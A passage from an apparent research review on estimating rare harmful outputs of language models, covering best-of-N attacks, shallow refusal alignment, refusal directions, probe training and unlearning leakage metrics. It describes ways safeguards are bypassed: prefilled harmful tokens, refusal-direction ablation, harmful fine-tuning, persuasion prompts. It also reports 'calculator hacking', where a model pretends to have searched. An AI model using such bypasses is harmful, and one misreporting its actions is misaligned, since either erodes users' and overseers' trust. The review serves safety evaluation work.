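*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the share of harmful requests that an attacker can get a model to answer within N attempts, where each attempt may reword the request. It assumes the chance of success varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests still unanswered after N attempts then shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where a small α means many requests have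 a chance of success near zero. If 40 per cent are unanswered after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, about 20 per cent will still be unanswered after 1,000.

In tests on GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, researchers predicted the result of 1,000 attempts from 100 with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. Using each request's observed success rate instead gave an average error of 12.0 points, because that method assumes a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed.

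The beta distribution assumes that almost every request has some chance of success, so the formula predicts that practically all of them will succeed eventually. This makes the method useful for forecasting attacks but unsuitable for testing whether a failure is gone.

A simpler approach is to fit a straight line to success rates on logarithmic scales and extend it. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, warn that such lines can mislead. The fitted points come from the same samples, so they are not independent, and the slope may change as the number of attempts grows. Reisizadeh and colleagues summarise their leakage curves with a fit of this kind, in which the share not yet leaked falls in proportion to k^(−γ). The fit is convenient for summarising the values of k they measured, but it is a weak basis for predicting leakage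 at larger values.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Importance sampling makes failures more common, then corrects for the increase. The tester samples from an altered distribution q instead of the original distribution p, and counts each failure y as p(y)/q(y) of a failure. If the alteration makes a harmful answer 1,000 times as likely, each occurrence counts as one-thousandth of a failure. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), q comes from the same model with a vector added to its internal activity to push it towards harmful answers.

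Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared importance sampling with activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's internal values and estimates its tail without having to find a failure. They used very small models, with one to four layers, that received random inputs and always chose the most probable next token. They first ran the models about 4.3 billion times to measure the probabilities of the target outputs, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method then had only 65,536 runs to estimate these probabilities, and importance sampling did better.

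Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that importance sampling often finds no input that triggers the rarest outputs, so it returns an estimate of zero. The best of Wu and Hilton's extrapolation methods tends to overestimate instead, which is usually less dangerous in a safety test than a false estimate of zero. Parulekar and Liu's own method was less biased, but the extrapolation method could still score better when the scoring penalised underestimates heavily.

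Importance sampling also works badly if the altered model's failures differ from the original model's. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) measured this similarity in *PosteriorBench*. They drew 50 million answers to each of 20 prompts from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small recent model, and collected those with features such as profanity or Chinese characters. Some features appeared only about once in 100,000 answers.

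They then tested methods for producing such answers more often without changing what they were like. Methods that used little compute, such as adding instructions to the prompt, improved little after about 100,000 runs of the model, and their answers were still unlike the originals at that point. Fine-tuning on genuine examples caught up with them after about a million runs and kept improving, but finding those examples requires the mass sampling that the methods are supposed to avoid. No method was accurate while using little compute, even though the model was small and the features were simple.

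### Failures that depend on the prompt

Scholten and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds apply only to fixed prompts. One response is to test on prompts that resemble real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took ChatGPT conversations from earlier OpenAI models, had a newer model write the next reply and measured how often it failed. They compared these failure rates with the rates after release, analysing about 1.3 million conversations in total.

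Across three GPT-5-series releases, most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 conversations and the actual rate was 35.2. The gap arose mainly because the simulation did not fully reproduce the real environment. Overall, the GPT-5.4 predictions were no more accurate than assuming that rates had not changed since the previous model, but they were more accurate than that assumption in eight of the 11 categories where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

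Williams and colleagues also point out that a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance that it does is about 10 per cent. Past conversations may also lack the prompts that trigger a new failure.

The poisoned-recipe experiment is an extreme case of that problem. The 100 clean answers to each ordinary question put an upper bound of about 3 per cent on its failure rate. Another 100,000 clean answers would have lowered that bound to about 0.003 per cent, but would still have given no information about the failure rate on questions with a nautical theme.

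Even if the failure rate were exactly zero on every tested prompt, training might have suppressed the failure rather than removed it, because the parameters could still hold the knowledge or tendency behind it.

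## What refusal training changes and what it leaves in place

In refusal training, a model first imitates example refusals to requests its developer wants it to decline, then earns rewards for refusing such requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI used this training to teach models either to answer a request in full or to give a hard refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that."

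In refusal training, the same sentence is a correct response to thousands of different requests, so nothing encourages variety. For *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues gave 330 harmful instructions to two chat models. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1 per cent of cases, and a 7-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma began with "I am unable" in 96.7 per cent.

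A model can learn to refuse in the same words whether or not it knows how to fulfil the request, so the uniform wording is no evidence about its knowledge. Yuan and colleagues give an example from OpenAI's o3. Two prompts asked for the same technical details about igniting a firework composition from a distance, but one sounded slightly more malicious. The model refused that one and answered the other in full. A tester who saw only the refusal could not have known that o3 could supply the details.

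### The first few tokens

The probability of a whole answer is the probability of its opening times the probability of the rest given that opening. Training can therefore make a harmful answer rare by changing only how answers begin. Suppose model A starts a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and completes 90 per cent of those it starts, while model B starts one 90 times in 10,000 but completes only 1 per cent. Both produce a complete harmful answer nine times in 100,000 attempts, so a tester who counts complete answers cannot tell them apart. But if something gets model A past the opening, it will usually complete the answer.

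Qi and colleagues call model A's condition shallow safety alignment. They compared the next-token probabilities of the Llama and Gemma chat models with those of their base models at each token of harmful answers. The KL divergence was much larger at the first few tokens than later on, which fits the steep early drop in the branching factor that Yang and colleagues measured.

This comparison is not conclusive on its own, because once an answer is clearly harmful, the text so far may lead almost any language model to continue it in the same way. But the chat models also behaved as they would if training had made only a shallow change. When given the first ten tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat went on to produce harmful content for 51.5 per cent of requests, compared with almost none when it wrote the whole answer itself. Varying the sampling settings produced harmful answers to 54.9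 per cent of requests, which is consistent with the harmful answers that Scholten and colleagues found by sampling on JailbreakBench.

The base models, which had no refusal training, showed the reverse effect. The Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6 per cent of the requests and the Gemma base model to 85.4 per cent. When their answers had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rates fell to 2.1 and 1.0 per cent. The base models had learned from ordinary text that instructions rarely follow such an apology, so changing a few tokens was enough to make them look safe.

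Retraining gives further evidence that the harmful content survived. After six updates on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5 to 87.9 per cent. Six updates are almost certainly too few to teach a model the content of answers to hundreds of other requests, so the model must already have held most of it. The retraining changed the probabilities of the first few tokens most. When Qi and colleagues added a constraint that kept token probabilities close to their original values, mainly for the first five tokens, retraining on the same examples raised the rate only to 4.6 per cent.

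Qi and colleagues trace the shallowness to the training data. People who write example refusals refuse from the start, not halfway through a harmful answer. In reinforcement learning, the model is rewarded or penalised for its own responses, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful beginning from which it could learn to recover.

### A direction for refusal

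A language model computes a long list of numbers for each token at each layer. A direction is a pattern of change in those numbers, and researchers often find that changing the numbers along a direction makes some property of the output stronger or weaker. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found such a direction for refusal in each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters.

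Suppressing the refusal direction stopped the models from refusing most harmful requests and otherwise left them working much as before. Strengthening it made them refuse harmless requests too. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Suppressing a direction teaches a model nothing new, so the harmful answers that followed must have drawn on knowledge the model already had.

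The effect varied in strength. After the change, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 22.6 per cent of requests on one benchmark with its standard system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation, and 79.9 per cent without it. Later work also complicates the single-direction account. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, found that refusal in larger recent models depends on several directions, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that different kinds of refusal have different directions.

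### Comparing the inside of a model before and after training

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base models with their post-trained versions, mainly in the Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B families. To find where a model stores a fact, they used pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They ran the model on the false statement but replaced its internal activity at one token and one layer with activity from the true statement. If this moved the model's output from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", that location carried some of the relevant knowledge. They repeated the test at every token and layer to map where the knowledge was stored.

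The maps for the Llama base model and its finished post-trained version correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements, although individual locations differed by as much as half the scale. Copying activity from the base model into the post-trained one nearly always worked, but copying in the other direction often failed. Post-training therefore added new ways of representing facts without disabling the old ones.

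Post-training also preserved the direction that separates true statements from false ones. A classifier fitted to the base model's activity recognised true statements in the post-trained Llama model with an accuracy within four percentage points of one fitted to the post-trained model.

The post-trained Llama model refused 98 per cent of harmful requests. Suppressing its own refusal direction cut this to 1 per cent, but suppressing the direction found in the base model cut it only to 95 per cent. Post-training therefore seems to have created a largely new mechanism for refusal, although the base model already refused 21 per cent of harmful requests.

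Du and colleagues used simple facts, such as those about cities, numbers and translations, which no one was trying to make the model forget. Their results show that post-training usually leaves knowledge where it was, but are only indirect evidence about dangerous knowledge. They also examined entropy neurons, units that make a model's output probabilities more or less spread out, much as a temperature setting does. These neurons were nearly the same before and after post-training, so they do not explain why post-trained models are more confident.

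### Recognising harm without refusing

A model could refuse a request because it represents the request as harmful, or because the request resembles others that it learned to refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated these possibilities in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* by examining a model's activity at two points in the prompt. At the last token of the user's instruction, activity depended mainly on whether the request was harmful, even if the model answered it. At the last token of the prompt, after the standard markers that follow the instruction, activity depended mainly on whether the model was about to refuse.

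To test whether the harmfulness and refusal signals have different effects, researchers added a question to each request asking whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, pushing the model's activity along the harmfulness direction changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

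This is good evidence that the directions differ, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged, because a refusal might also begin with "No". In the online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader asked what counted as refusal in this test. Zhao and colleagues replied that it meant answering "No", and that the refusal direction seems to work by directly producing refusal words.

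Retraining gives clearer evidence of the separation. When Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful requests, the harmfulness signal hardly changed. The signal also helped detect attacks. On prompts that used persuasion to get past a Qwen2 model's safeguards, a detector based on the signal was right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 17.8 per cent for Llama Guard 3, a separate model built for this purpose.

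The signal also persists beyond the prompt. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that it becomes clearer as a harmful answer gets longer, though mainly at special tokens that the researchers inserted. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) found that it also becomes clearer over long conversations that lead a model towards harmful output, but stays only weakly related to refusal.

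Such measurements are easy to overinterpret. In *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, Maruyama, Pace and colleagues tracked seven categories of harm across 39 versions of Olmo 3 7B, from the start of pre-training to the finished model. Even near the start, when the model had learned almost nothing, a simple classifier separated harmful from harmless prompts very well because the two sets used different words. With more carefully matched prompts, the scores started around chance and rose during training. Much of the structure formed during pre-training, and the largest single shift came with imitation training.

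A model can also recognise that a request is harmful without knowing how to fulfil it. For example, it might represent a question about nerve agents as dangerous but not know how to make one. The separation of harmfulness from refusal shows that a model can stop refusing and still recognise harm, but an evaluator would need other evidence to show that the model has the dangerous knowledge.

### Teaching a model to stop partway

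Qi and colleagues also tried to make the change deeper. They further trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests paired with refusals. In half of the training cases, the refusal came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, so the model learned to stop even after it had begun to give one. They also included ordinary requests paired with the model's original answers to preserve its other behaviour. The table shows how often the model produced harmful content before and after this training.

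| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer in place | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens in place | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Varied sampling settings, same 330 requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, another set of requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |
| Prompts optimised to defeat the safeguards, same 330 requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |

The model's usefulness barely changed. Judges preferred its answers on ordinary tasks to those of an older model 49.5 per cent of the time, down from 51.8 per cent. Harmful retraining could still undo the protection, although it was less effective in several cases.

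Harmful content clearly fell with Qi and colleagues' method, but there is no reason to expect more varied outputs. They did not measure diversity, and the method teaches the model to give the usual refusals in more situations, which probably reduces variety if it affects variety at all.

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reached a similar result by dividing preference training into stages. On the study's own scale, staged training suppressed the 20th to 100th tokens of unsafe answers 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO did. Both methods make harmful answers harder to continue, which brings model A closer to model B. But they work by lowering the probabilities of harmful tokens, so their success does not show that the knowledge behind those tokens is gone.

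### Training against a model's internal activity

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (September 2026) trained its models using probes, small classifiers that detect harmfulness in a model's internal activity, and no example refusals. The researchers started with two models that complied with harmful requests, a Llama 3 8B model from which they had removed refusal and a Mistral 7B model whose developers had given it no safeguards. At each step the model wrote answers, the probe scored its activity, and training pushed that activity towards the harmless side, while a KL penalty limited other changes.

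The method failed when the probe was fixed. Training shifted the activity across the probe's boundary, so the probe soon detected no harm, but the answers still scored above 0.40 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers kept updating the probe to follow these shifts, harmful content fell substantially, and the selected versions kept at least 95 per cent of the original models' performance on general tests.

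The resulting models refused explicitly in at most 1 per cent of their answers to harmful requests. Some answers turned to a harmless subject, and others appeared to comply but contained nothing usable. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model said that a "bomb" is a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. A large share of the answers, especially from Mistral, were broken text.

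These replies took more forms than a stock refusal, but the researchers did not measure diversity, and broken text could raise a diversity score without being useful. A common test for refusals would also give misleading results on these replies. Arditi and colleagues, for example, counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". By that measure, the probe-trained models would seem to refuse hardly ever, so evaluators also have to judge the content of the answers.

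Removing refusal directions changed the probe-trained models' harmfulness scores by only −0.03 to +0.07, but raised the standard Llama 3 8B chat model's score from 0.09 to 0.76. This difference is expected because the probe-trained models did not rely on ordinary refusals. It doesn't show that they had lost the harmful knowledge.

New probes could still detect harmfulness in the trained models, with AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 before training. The researchers present this as an advantage because developers can keep monitoring the models. The scores may partly reflect differences in wording, as in the early Olmo versions, although the probes also worked on other sets of prompts. The researchers also caution that they did not test adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a specific defence. Earlier work has shown that such attacks can defeat defences based on internal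 activity, so the results do not establish that the models are secure.

### Replacing refusals with safe completions

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a wider move from bare refusals towards explanations and safer alternatives. OpenAI made this change in GPT-5. In the method that Yuan and colleagues describe, called safe completion, the model learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. During reinforcement learning, each response to a safety-related prompt gets the reward

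r = h · s,

where h is its helpfulness and s its safety, both between 0 and 1. Suppose a detailed harmful answer has h = 0.9 and s = 0, a one-sentence refusal has h = 0.1 and s = 1, and a general safety overview has h = 0.6 and s = 1. Their rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6. Under this reward a bare refusal is safe but rarely the best response.

Yuan and colleagues compared two models that were meant to differ only in whether they had learned hard refusals or safe completions. They used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT and sampled four answers to each. The safe-completion model was safer on prompts with both legitimate and harmful uses and about as safe on the rest, though it gave slightly more unsafe answers to malicious requests about illicit activity. Its safe answers to malicious prompts scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. In a separate test on illicit behaviour,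 human reviewers rated 90 per cent of its answers safe, compared with 87 per cent for the refusal-trained model.

The difference between released models was larger. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by nine percentage points on dual-use prompts and by ten points on malicious ones. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7 per cent of GPT-5's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's. But GPT-5 also differed from o3 in its design, data and general ability, so safe completion may account for only part of the improvement.

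Yuan and colleagues measured helpfulness, not diversity. On their scale, a hard refusal scores 1 and a concrete, appropriate alternative scores 3, so the higher scores suggest that replies now depended more on the user's request and therefore varied more across prompts. Repeated answers to one prompt might still be very similar, and GPT-5's replies could also follow a stock form, with an apology followed by general advice and offers of help.

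Safe completion does not directly train the model to lose dangerous knowledge, because the reward depends only on the prompt and the final response. When GPT-5 received the firework question that o3 had answered, it wrote in its reasoning that it should leave out specific currents and resistances. Its reply was longer and more specific to the question than a stock refusal. The reply left out those details but gave no sign that the model had lost them.

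## Unlearning that makes answers to forbidden questions more uniform

Unlearning is more ambitious than refusal training because it aims to remove dangerous knowledge from the model entirely. Most methods train the model against a forget set of unwanted answers. Researchers disagree about whether this training should make answers to forbidden questions as uniform as possible or as uncertain as possible.

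Much of the evidence comes from *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that makes it easy to build a control model that was never trained on the material to be forgotten. It contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictional authors. Researchers train a model on all 4,000 answers, then choose some of the authors as the forget set and try to make the model forget them. Because the authors are fictional, they can't have appeared in the model's pre-training data. Researchers can therefore build the control by repeating the extra training without the forget set, which takes little compute.

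### Three common objectives

Most unlearning methods minimise a sum of two losses,

forget loss + λ · retain loss.

The forget loss applies to the forget set, the retain loss preserves the model's other behavior, and λ sets the balance between them. Let π be the probability that the model gives the forbidden answer to a question, and let π₀ be the same probability for the starting model.

Gradient difference uses ln π as its forget loss, so training directly lowers the probability of the forbidden answer. Its retain loss rewards correct answers to other questions. Without the retain loss, the method is plain gradient ascent. A weakness of the forget loss is that it has no lower limit. Halving the probability lowers the loss by 0.69 whether the answer started at one in two or one in a billion, so training keeps lowering the probability after the answer has practically disappeared. *BLADE*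 (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) used gradient ascent on a tenth of the TOFU authors, and the model's score for general usefulness fell to zero. Gradient difference left it at 0.435, compared with 0.591 for the control.

*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced a more stable loss of the same name, usually shortened to NPO. It adapts DPO by keeping only the worse response from each pair:

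forget loss = (2/β) ln(1 + (π/π₀)^β).

This can never fall below zero, and *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) credits that lower bound for the method's stability. Differentiating the loss shows that its gradient with respect to ln π is 2r^β/(1 + r^β) times as large as in gradient ascent, where r = π/π₀. The two gradients start out equal, and NPO's shrinks as the forbidden answer becomes less likely. When the answer is a millionth as likely as it was, NPO's gradient has fallen to 0.2 per cent of its original size if β is 0.5, but only to 67 per cent if β is 0.05. NPO turns into gradient ascent as β approaches zero, as *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) points out.

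Representation misdirection (RMU), from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, works on the model's internal activity instead of its output probabilities. Let M be the activity at a chosen layer, and M₀ the activity at the same layer of the starting model. On forbidden text, training minimises

‖M − c·u‖²,

the squared distance between M and a fixed random direction u, scaled by a constant c. On other text it minimises ‖M − M₀‖², which keeps the activity as it was. Forbidden subjects then produce meaningless activity, which the later layers have to turn into an answer.

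None of these forget losses specifies what the model should say instead. The replacement could be one fixed wrong answer, many different guesses or broken text, which differ greatly in diversity.

### Lowering entropy to stop rare leaks

Scholten and colleagues choose the first of these outcomes. If a treated model's most probable answer is harmless, making it give that answer every time would stop the leaks that sampling reveals. They therefore add two terms to an existing unlearning loss, in their case NPO:

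L = L_NPO + λ_f · H_forget + λ_r · H_retain.

H_forget is the average token entropy over the answers in the forget set, and H_retain is the same average over the data the model should keep. The weight λ_f is positive, so training lowers entropy on forbidden questions. The weight λ_r is negative and small, so training slightly raises entropy on the retained data to protect the variety of ordinary answers.

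They also switch to greedy decoding (temperature zero) when the probability of the most probable token averages above 0.9 across an answer. They chose this threshold because average confidence during training stayed well below it.

The entropy loss can help only on questions where another answer is already more likely than the forbidden one. Suppose that after unlearning, a wrong answer has a probability of 0.7, while the forbidden answer and five others have 0.05 each. One way to lower the entropy is to raise every probability to the fourth power and rescale. This cuts the forbidden answer's probability from one in 20 to about one in 38,000. But if the forbidden answer is still the most likely, with a probability of 0.4 against 0.1 for each of six others, the same operation raises its probability to 0.98.

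Scholten and colleagues tested their method on TOFU with Phi-1.5, a small model. They measured leakage by ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that an answer shares, in order, with the true one. With a tenth of the authors in the forget set, greedy answers scored 0.70 after RMU, 0.33 after gradient difference, 0.22 after NPO and 0.20 after their own method, a small improvement over NPO. The method had a larger effect on the spread of the leakage scores, whose standard deviation approached zero as λ_f rose.

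They conclude that this eliminates the risk of leaks during sampling. That is true only if the answer the model consistently gives is harmless. If that answer contains the forbidden information, every sample will leak it.

The side effects were mild. Questions about real authors and world facts were not part of the training, and a sufficiently negative λ_r made the answers to them more varied than those of the model with NPO alone. The entropy loss on the forget set reduced usefulness only slightly, even without the term that protects other answers. At full strength, it lowered the usefulness score from 0.503 to 0.492 with a tenth of the authors in the forget set, and to 0.469 with a twentieth. Lowering the temperature for every question also reduced the spread of leakage scores, but it made answers to unrelated questions more alike too.

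This method deliberately reduces the diversity of answers as its safety mechanism. Its objective has no term that brings the model closer to the never-trained control, so if the method succeeded, it would suppress failures rather than remove them.

### Raising entropy to imitate ignorance

Several methods from 2026 do the opposite. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* that when training makes one answer less likely, the lost probability may move to another specific answer, such as a close synonym. The distribution then stays peaked, and the model does not reach what they call "true ignorance", which in their view would leave it uncertain.

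The PALU method first uses a language model to find the words that carry the sensitive content. It then acts only on the first three tokens of each such passage, because a model that fails to produce the start of a name rarely produces the rest. At those positions, it takes the 5,000 tokens that the starting model rated most probable and pulls their scores towards a common value. When it acted on the top token alone, general usefulness collapsed to about 0.0001. A penalty on the KL divergence keeps the model's behaviour on ordinary words close to what it was.

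PALU did well on TOFU's main measure of forgetting, which compares the treated model with the control and has a maximum of 1. With 5% of the authors in the forget set, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.92 with PALU and 0.63 with NPO. But PALU matched the control poorly on another test, which measures how often the model gives text about forgotten authors a higher probability than comparable text it has never seen. The starting model scored 1.0, the control 0.36 and PALU 0.14, so PALU had made the forgotten text less probable than it would be to a model never trained on it. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute it to prioritizing strong suppression over matching the control.

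Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should LLMs Forget*, offer evidence for the link between ignorance and uncertainty. They measured entropy at the positions of the only words in a sentence that need forgetting, such as "Carrie" in "Stephen King's first published novel is Carrie". Entropy there was substantially higher for made-up facts, which the model could not have learned, than for facts it had memorised. Their method therefore raises entropy at these positions.

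It also rewards tokens that belong to a refusal. The entropy term makes the model uncertain about the title if it tries to give one, while the reward for refusing makes whole answers more alike. Refusal is also a doubtful imitation of ignorance, since a model that never learned a fact will often guess. After training, entropy at the fact positions was higher than with competing methods. But the tests had no control model that had never been trained on the facts, so the result doesn't show whether entropy had reached the right level or exceeded it.

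Toufikuzzaman and colleagues try to avoid going too far. Their forget loss for each token is

max(0, τ ln V − H),

where H is the token's entropy, V the size of the vocabulary and τ a fraction between 0 and 1. Once the entropy reaches τ ln V, the loss is zero and training leaves the token alone. With τ at 0.5 and a vocabulary of 128,000, for example, training would stop at the uncertainty of a choice among about 358 equally likely tokens. Removing this ceiling lowered the method's overall score on a Harry Potter test from 0.823 to 0.780.

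A ceiling limits uncertainty, but no single ceiling suits every question. A model that has no information about an author might spread its probability over ten plausible genres on one question and over just "yes" and "no" on another. The table compares the control with the extreme result of each approach on an imaginary question where the control splits its probability evenly among ten single-token answers.

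| Model | Probability of the forbidden answer | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Never-trained control | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| Entropy lowered until one wrong answer remains | 0 | 0 |
| Entropy raised until all 128,000 tokens are equally likely | 0.000008 | 11.8 |

Both treated models would pass a test that checks only for the forbidden answer, but neither behaves like the control. Entropy should match the control's on each question, and a rule that always lowers or always raises it will fail to do this on some questions.

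### Leakage across 200 answers per question

Reisizadeh and colleagues compared many of these methods using leak@k, the expected worst leakage score among k sampled answers. They drew 200 answers to each question on three benchmarks. They tested a small Llama 3.2 model on 400 TOFU questions about 20 forgotten authors, Llama 2 7B on 100 MUSE-News questions about BBC articles, and Zephyr 7B on biology questions from WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge.

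On TOFU, a classifier judged whether each answer implied the true one. The scores below are the share of questions for which at least one of k answers leaked the true answer. The temperature was 1, with no top-p cut-off. The last column shows how often the model correctly answered questions about authors it was supposed to remember.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 128 | Retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|
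| Starting model | 0.288 | 0.886 | 0.369 |
| Never-trained control | 0.169 | 0.622 | 0.382 |
| Gradient difference | 0.261 | 0.835 | 0.364 |
| NPO | 0.206 | 0.745 | 0.369 |
| NPO with entropy loss | 0.246 | 0.764 | 0.377 |
| BLUR-NPO | 0.109 | 0.552 | 0.350 |
| RULE | 0.001 | 0.041 | 0.397 |

BLUR-NPO uses the NPO loss but gives forgetting priority over retention when the two conflict. RULE is Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, here combined with gradient difference.

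They read the rising scores as evidence that almost all existing methods fail to make models forget. But the control, which never saw the answers, produced 17 per cent of them on the first attempt and 62 per cent within 128 attempts, so leakage alone doesn't prove that a model remembers. The control had learned about 180 similar authors, which probably helped it guess, and some questions have few plausible answers. Its correct guesses must have been concentrated on the easier questions, because if every question had leaked at the average rate of 17 per cent per attempt, practically all of them would have leaked within 128 attempts.

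A better measure is the share of the gap between the starting model and the control that a method closes. NPO closed 69 per cent of it at k = 1 and 53 per cent at k = 128, while gradient difference closed about 20 per cent at both. So NPO left some memory behind, but most of its leaks are the kind that a model trained without the data would also produce.

BLUR-NPO leaked less than the control at every k, so its average gives no sign of leftover memory, but individual questions might. Reisizadeh and colleagues asked for the main field of Ji-Yeon Park, a fictitious author who writes about leadership. The control answered psychology, even in the worst of 128 attempts. BLUR-NPO also answered psychology when given a single attempt, but its worst of 128 attempts gave leadership. This one example could be luck. Comparing the two models question by question, rather than by their averages, would show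 whether there are more such cases than chance would produce.

An average over single answers can also hide changes in opposite directions. For NPO, average leakage was 19.0 per cent with greedy decoding and 20.5 per cent with sampling, but only because two larger changes almost cancelled out. On the 81 per cent of questions that were safe under greedy decoding, sampling raised the leakage rate from zero to 10.7 per cent. On the 19 per cent that were unsafe, it lowered the rate from 100 to 62.4 per cent.

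The top-p setting mattered more than temperature. On TOFU, leakage barely increased with k at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.2, but it did increase at a temperature of 0.2 with no top-p cut-off. A low temperature makes unlikely tokens rarer but doesn't rule them out, so they can still turn up in 128 attempts.

Leakage was higher on MUSE-News, where responses were scored by the share of the true answer's keywords they contained. With 128 attempts, the starting model scored 0.97, NPO 0.94, gradient difference 0.93 and BLUR-NPO 0.79. The control leaked facts here besides the bus number, such as how many jobs Vodafone would cut. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) has since used leak@k on the same two benchmarks, with 200 samples and k = 64, and also runs tests that retrain the model on the forgotten data.

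### Leaking less than a model that never knew

RULE stands out in the table because its leakage is so far below the control's. It starts with a model that has already been through ordinary unlearning and repeats three steps:

1. Sample 20 answers to each forbidden question and five to each question that the model should still answer.
2. Use the classifier to find the forbidden answers that leak and add them to the forget set. Add correct answers to the other questions to the retain set.
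3. Run the unlearning method again on the enlarged sets.

After three rounds, the model had trained against its own leaks in many different wordings. It gave the true answer in about 1 in 1,000 attempts, compared with about 1 in 6 for the control.

Reisizadeh and colleagues treat this as the best result in the study. It is if the goal is to keep the answers from users, but it is evidence against the knowledge having been removed. A student who guesses every answer on a test of 100 questions with four options each has about a one in three trillion chance of getting none right. A score of zero therefore suggests that the student knows the answers and is avoiding them, or is not really attempting the questions. By the same reasoning, a score far below the control's suggests avoidance rather than ignorance.

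This is an inference that leakage scores alone cannot confirm. The model may hold information about which answers to avoid, or it may have learned to reply irrelevantly to anything about these 20 authors, which would not require remembering any answers. Either way, it behaves differently from a model that never had the data. RULE's good score on the retained authors does rule out a general breakdown. Reisizadeh and colleagues also state that RULE does not harm output diversity, because it trains only on the model's own outputs, but they report no measurement of diversity.

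The size of the improvement may also depend on the test. On TOFU, RULE was trained on the same questions and with the same classifier that were later used to measure its leakage. On MUSE-News, it was trained on newly written questions that did not overlap with the test, and its score at k = 128 was 0.68, compared with 0.79 for BLUR-NPO, the model it started from. The benchmarks also differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reusing the questions.

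Other work has found models that fall below the control, a problem known as over-forgetting. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported that several earlier methods had much lower ROUGE scores than the control on TOFU, and took this as a sign that their answers were mostly nonsense. *FaLW* (2026) compared probabilities on the forget set and found that the SalUn method consistently pushed them below those of a retrained model.

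Some scoring rules reward over-forgetting. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues combine usefulness, the probability of the forbidden answer and its ROUGE score into one number that always improves as leakage falls. The results below are for a forget set containing a tenth of the TOFU authors.

| | Usefulness | Probability of the forbidden answer | ROUGE | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never-trained control | 0.591 | 0.116 | 0.379 | 0.677 |
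| BLADE | 0.593 | 0.009 | 0.039 | 0.803 |

The BLADE paper describes the control as an upper bound, but BLADE beats it by a clear margin on the combined score. That score therefore measures how well a model keeps the answers out of its outputs rather than how closely it resembles the control. The paper also reports that BLADE's protection weakens when someone retrains the model on the forgotten data.

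Abnormal answers can compromise privacy, since a model that gives them only about forgotten people would reveal who asked to be forgotten. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) tests whether an outsider who sees only a model's replies can tell which records it has unlearned. The test gives each reply an abnormality score and compares replies about forgotten authors with replies about invented authors who were never in the training data. Ideally, the two sets are indistinguishable, with an AUROC of 0.5.

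### Chance accuracy and broken text on WMDP

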